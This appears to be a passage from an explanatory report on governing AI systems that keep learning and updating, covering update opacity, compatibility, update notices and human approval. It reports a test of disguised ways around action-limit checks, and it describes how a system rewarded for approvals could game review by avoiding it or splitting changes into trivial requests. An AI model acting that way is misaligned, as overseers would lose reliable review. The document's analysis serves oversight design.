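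Claims can also arrive years after the harm. A developer that saves a checkpoint every five hours will have about 17,500 after ten years, and storing them all would take nearly a million gigabytes for a 54-gigabyte model. It would be cheaper to keep one full checkpoint a month, along with the data and settings needed to rebuild the ones in between. But rebuilding may not produce exactly the same weights, and people may have had some of their data erased in the meantime.

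It isn't clear that a court could order a replay. According to Covington, Denmark's draft law lets courts order documents that a company creates by organising existing information, while Finland's draft limits orders to the way existing evidence is presented. A replay goes beyond both because it runs a new experiment on an old model. An operator could agree in its contract with customers to let an independent laboratory replay disputed cases.

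### A persistent identity for robots that learn

A record has to belong to a particular robot, but over the years a robot's weights, skills, model supplier and even body may change while its name stays the same. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) proposed tying a robot's identity to its authority instead of its weights. Each robot would have a written commitment stating what the robot is for, what it must never do, which abilities and kinds of memory it may have, which bodies it may use, who may update it, and how people audit it. Software would calculate a fingerprint of this document to serve as the robot's identity.

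The robot could then learn freely within those limits, and the software would add each change to a signed log. Any new authority would require the operator's signature, which would change the fingerprint on a public record. After an accident, investigators could see which robot acted and what it had permission to do at the time. The robot itself would not become legally responsible. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite a European expert group that found no need for that, because people or organisations can answer for the harm.

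A separate program enforces the limits by checking what each action would affect. In a software test, Qin and colleagues tried 32 disguised ways around such checks. A check based on command names let through 75% of them, while one that traced what each action affected let through none. That is a good result for a small set of attacks, but it depends on a program that can judge effects correctly, and nobody can build one for every possible action. The researchers also built the robot software they present as their main example.

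The case against relying on behaviour tests alone is convincing. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answers to all 24 questions in a test of how they handled rules and permissions. If a supplier replaced one with the other, the test would not reveal it.

The proposal helps less with harms that a system causes while acting within its authority. The insurance tool had permission to recommend refusals, and a discriminatory refusal has the same immediate effect as a fair one. A persistent identity would show who gave the tool that permission, but investigators would still need the learning record and the matched applications to find the discrimination.

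Privacy is a serious objection to detailed logs, because a log that can reconstruct everything a household robot did also records how the household lives. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual systems could raise privacy concerns. Qin and colleagues would let people erase a memory and keep only a signed note that it was erased, though they accept that investigators could then no longer recover its content. Even a digital fingerprint of the deleted fact can reveal it. Someone looking for a deleted postcode could calculate the fingerprint of every postcode in the country and find the match, unless the software had mixed a secret random number into the original fingerprint and deleted that number too.

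Nobody has run a robot through its whole working life under this scheme, so the burden it would impose is unknown. The largest part may be the demand on people's attention. If each of the 40 warehouse robots asked for new authority once an hour, a supervisor would get 320 requests in an eight-hour shift, or one every 90 seconds, and would soon approve them without reading. Qin and colleagues suggest lighter approval for routine requests within limits agreed beforehand. The operator holds the signing key and may later be a defendant, so an outside body should keep a copy of the log's fingerprints. This would expose later changes to the log without giving that body the household's or warehouse's data.

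## Dividing work between people and a system that keeps changing

A supervisor who can't check everything a system does has to know which results need checking, and people mostly learn this from experience. A doctor may notice that a diagnostic tool is dependable with young patients but poor with old ones, so she accepts its advice for the young and diagnoses the old herself. Researchers call this kind of knowledge a mental model. With it, a person and a mediocre system can be very accurate together, but it describes the version the person learned from, which may differ from the current one.

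Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned to recognise the 20 it gets wrong and handles those correctly herself. Together they get all 100 right. An update then raises the system's accuracy to 85%. Five of its 15 errors are familiar, and she catches them. The other ten are in cases it used to get right, so she accepts its answers, and the team's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. She also keeps doing 15 cases by hand that the system would now get right.

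### How a better system can make a worse team

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or get the correct answer another way and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted every answer would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

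Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. When the update only removed errors, so that Marvin failed on small blue squares instead of all blue squares, the teams did better. When it added new kinds of error, they did worse than teams that got no update, because the workers had to relearn which objects Marvin got wrong.

The game's payments show how long it can take to recover the earnings lost after an update. In the 100-case example, the user earns 320 cents before the update (80 × 4). Afterwards, she earns 120 cents if she keeps her old habits (70 × 4 − 10 × 16) and 340 cents once she has learned the new pattern. If she needs 50 cases to adjust, she loses 100 cents. She then gains only 20 cents per 100 cases, so she needs 500 more cases to make up the loss. If a similar update arrives before then, the team may never benefit from either update.

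Marvin's users found out at once whether each answer was right. Outside a game, feedback may come weeks later or not at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research in which people with little feedback used rules of thumb that made them rely on a system too much or too little. People could therefore take much longer to relearn when to rely on a system than Marvin's users did.

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with people using a language model before and after an update, but language models do change in the way that caused the trouble. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put each of 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. On all three tests, every upgrade raised the success rate on some questions and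 lowered it on others. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but the success rate reliably fell on 6% of the questions.

The instructions people wrote for an old model can make the losses larger when a new one replaces it. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judge whether documents are relevant to a search. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28% of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right, compared with only 11.5% with another prompt.

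Other studies suggest that people adjust slowly. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering false answers hadn't changed their trust in language models, while 31% said they had lost a lot of trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that compared a model's claims with the evidence for them. Its 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface, but their reliance on the model didn't change significantly. A developer who wants to know whether users have adapted to an update should therefore measure which answers users accept, since a survey about trust could be misleading.

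### Update opacity

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, named the underlying problem "update opacity". It occurs when even an expert can't tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. For example, a doctor enters the same symptoms for two very similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis may be an improvement or a new mistake. The same thing can happen to a doctor who works at two hospitals whose copies of a system have learned from different patients.

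One objection is that human experts also change their minds without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that a doctor can ask a colleague to explain the change, and that one colleague affects far fewer patients than a widely used system. A doctor can also ask a language model to explain, but the new version normally has no record of how the old one reached its answer, so its explanation of the difference may be only a plausible guess.

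*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) adds that an explanation is useful only if it reaches people in a form they can use at the time. The paper imagines a system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and re-examine. After the hospital's scanners change, the provider retrains the system. Its overall accuracy improves slightly and it stays within its legal approval, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations in borderline cases change more often than before.

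Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about this keeps a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that this doctor knew how the system had changed.

### Telling users what changed

Ferrario and Hatherley recommend a notice when a change is large enough to affect how people should use the system. The provider records a set of measurements m, such as accuracy and robustness, and tells users about update i if

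Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε,

where m₀ is the set of measurements at release, Δ is the distance between the two sets, and ε is a limit chosen for the setting. In the stroke example, doctors would see a short banner saying that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, with details one tap away. Managers and auditors would get fuller records.

The rule depends heavily on what the provider measures. In the 100-case example, average accuracy changes by only five points, although 25 answers have switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The provider should therefore count changed answers for each group of patients, much as *RADE* counts changed types of outcome.

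Comparing each update with the version at release also means that once a system has moved beyond the limit, every later update triggers another notice, even if users have long since adapted. It would be better to compare each update with the version users last learned about. Slow drift would still trigger a notice eventually, because that version stays the same until the next notice. Safety tests still need their original, fixed baseline.

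Even a well-timed notice takes attention from other work, and a doctor who sees one every day will stop reading them. A notice alone may not help much anyway. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls in a simple grid game. After each round of corrections, most participants saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep.

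When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who watched the old and new versions replay the board they had just corrected chose correctly between them only 42% of the time. People who saw a board chosen to bring out the difference were right 72.7% of the time. The replay was better for judging that one board, but people learned little from it about the rest of the agent's behaviour.

A good notice should therefore include examples of where the old and new versions differ most. The researchers could easily find such examples in the game because they knew the score for every move. In medicine, somebody has to work out which differences matter. A provider may leave out embarrassing examples, so the hospital should choose some of the examples itself.

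### Compatible updates and fixed versions

A developer can also make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the 100-case example, that is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. They then train the new version to minimise

L + λD,

where L is the ordinary training error, D counts only errors on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how much those new errors matter. On data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, ordinary retraining preserved only 40% to 76% of the old correct answers. The extra term raised this at little cost in accuracy at first, but very high compatibility made the new version noticeably less accurate.

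Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *MUSCLE* (2024) and reduced new errors by up to 40%. They also argue that when the old and new versions are both wrong, repeating the old mistake is better than making a different one, because users may have learned to work around it. That makes sense if the mistake is a clumsy date format, but not if it is a dangerous drug dose. Compatibility is also hard to measure where experts disagree about the right answer. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, which has no universally accepted definition or test.

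An operator could also keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026) tried this with 10% of requests in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In the best of the three cases they describe, accuracy rose by 1.8 points, or about three programming problems out of 164. The other two showed no clear gain, because the old model also failed on requests that the new one could handle. The most useful warning sign varied with the task and the update. This approach also requires the operator to pay for two models.

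For critical work, a hospital or bank may prefer a fixed version that changes only when its staff are ready. Like any frozen model, that version becomes outdated, and a version that seems fixed may still change. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) found that the default name "opus" in Anthropic's coding agent switches to the newest Claude Opus model without notice, so users who want to stay on one model have to specify an exact version.

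Even specifying an exact model version may not guarantee consistent behavior. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment run on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect that was strong in May had vanished by June, and the researchers suspect an unannounced update. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that on six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different end date for its training data and wrote longer comments. Users could have noticed the change only by asking the model about itself.

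Both cases rest on indirect evidence, but an operator can cheaply check for such changes by sending the same few hundred questions every day and comparing the answers. Storing and running a model with downloadable weights gives stronger protection, though the operator then has to maintain it and may have to accept a less capable model.

### Practice and the right to decline an update

After a large change, users can practise on cases where the new version behaves differently. If one case in ten has a new kind of error, 30 random cases contain about three examples, while 30 chosen cases could contain 15. The trainer should tell users that the chosen set has more errors than they will normally see, or they may come to distrust answers that are nearly always right.

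Giving each of 200 nurses half an hour of practice takes 100 hours of work, which is reasonable twice a year but impossible every week. Bansal and colleagues also doubt that developers can always summarise a complicated update in terms people understand.

Users could also have a right to decline an update. Some ChatGPT users protested in August 2025 when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described dependence on the model for work or other tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Many objected to having no choice, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show what most users thought.

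*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Two weeks seems too short for a business that has built its procedures around a model. But an unlimited right to keep a model would be worse, because the people most attached to it may be the ones it harms. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o.

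A sensible compromise is to give customers the right to delay ordinary updates for a few months, but not urgent safety repairs. If Cursor let every customer of its coding model stay on any version for three months, it would have to support more than 400 versions at once. It could instead offer one stable version each quarter, though that version would need its own monitoring and security work.

### People as teachers

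Users also change a system when they correct it, although many don't know that they are teaching it. Suppose a coding assistant makes 100 edits and 20 are faulty. A careful programmer catches 16 of the faults and approves 84 edits, of which about 5% are faulty. When she is in a hurry, she catches only four and approves 96, of which about 17% are faulty. If the assistant learns from her approvals, the share of faulty edits it learns from more than triples when she hurries. Her approval rate also rises from 84% to 96%, which makes the assistant appear to have improved.

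The experiment by Solomon and colleagues shows that even careful teachers can give good corrections in one situation and make an agent behave worse in others. People knew the rules and could easily spot the agent's bad moves, but in the group that received every update automatically, only 65% of updates improved the agent across all boards. That figure won't apply to other systems, because the agent switched between a few ready-made behaviours instead of learning new ones.

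A reward for approval can also distort how much review a system asks for. If an edit counts as approved whenever nobody objects, the system scores best by asking for review less often, especially when a fault would take months to appear. If it earns a point for every approval, it can split one change into ten trivial requests to earn ten points, while the reviewer gets used to clicking "yes". Composer's unnecessary clarifying questions were similar. A rule that the system can't change should therefore determine which actions need review. The reward should depend on later results, such as whether the code still works after a month, even though this slows learning.

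Permission to teach the system should depend on how many people a lesson affects. Anyone can teach their own assistant to write shorter emails. A lesson that changes a shared system should come from someone who knows the subject, sees how the cases turn out and is accountable for the result. In the stroke example, senior stroke doctors could approve lessons about transfers, and nurses and junior doctors could propose them. Nobody should be able to change a safety limit through everyday corrections. Requiring senior approval slows the system's learning and passes on the senior doctors' blind spots, so they should have to respond to each proposal they reject.

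When users disagree, averaging their corrections can satisfy nobody. If one doctor wants an alert at a 10% risk of stroke and another at 50%, an alert at 30% is too late for one and too early for the other. If they disagree about how often such patients have a stroke, the hospital can check what happened to past patients. If they prefer different layouts, each can have their own. But if they disagree about how much risk the hospital should accept, someone with authority has to decide and record the reason. Until then, the system shouldn't learn from either doctor on that point.

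A majority vote is a poor substitute because seven doctors who like short summaries could outvote three pharmacists who need the full list of drugs, and that could harm patients.

### Whether human approval still works

A developer that updates a model every five hours could ask a person to approve each version. If a reviewer checked 100 changed answers per update and spent a minute on each, a month's 144 updates would take 240 hours, about the work of one and a half full-time employees. A large company can afford that, but a hospital using the model probably can't.

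The bigger problem is that reviewers may not recognise a bad update. If 14 of the 144 updates were harmful, reviewers would miss about four at the better detection rate in the grid game (72.7%) and about eight at the worse rate (42%). Experts might do better than the game's players, but they would also have to stay alert through a long series of harmless updates. Signing every update could then make reviewers look responsible for faults they had little chance of finding.

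Approval of individual actions has a similar weakness. The user in the 100-case example could reject any answer, but ten errors still got through because she relied on what she knew about the old version. Approval works better when the reviewer can check the facts independently. An accountant who compares a payment with the invoice and the original order can catch a wrong amount even if the payment system keeps changing.

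An operator can measure whether review still works by giving reviewers old cases in which the system's advice is known to be wrong. If doctors catch 18 of 20 such errors before an update and 11 afterwards, their approval has become a much weaker safeguard. The test takes up doctors' time, but using old cases means that no patient is at risk.

For frequent updates, automatic release checks should do the routine comparison, and people should make the decisions that the checks depend on. They should start with goals. Suppose the hospital decides that missing a serious stroke is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary transfer. If p is the chance of a serious stroke, transfer is the better choice when

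20p > 1 − p,

that is, when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The system can learn to estimate p from experience, but people have to choose the number 20, because it expresses how much they care about each kind of mistake.

They should also set limits on how the system may change. The hospital might hold back any update that moves the transfer rate for an age group by more than two points until a senior doctor has examined it. It could also let the system learn every day but give doctors a new version only once a quarter, so they have time to learn how it behaves. Improvements would then arrive up to three months late, so urgent fixes would need a faster route.

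People should decide in advance when the system must stop learning or be taken out of use, such as after a certain number of missed strokes or a sharp fall in the errors doctors catch. Someone on every shift needs the authority to stop the system without first proving what went wrong. Doctors also need regular practice at working without it, or they may hesitate to turn it off when they should.
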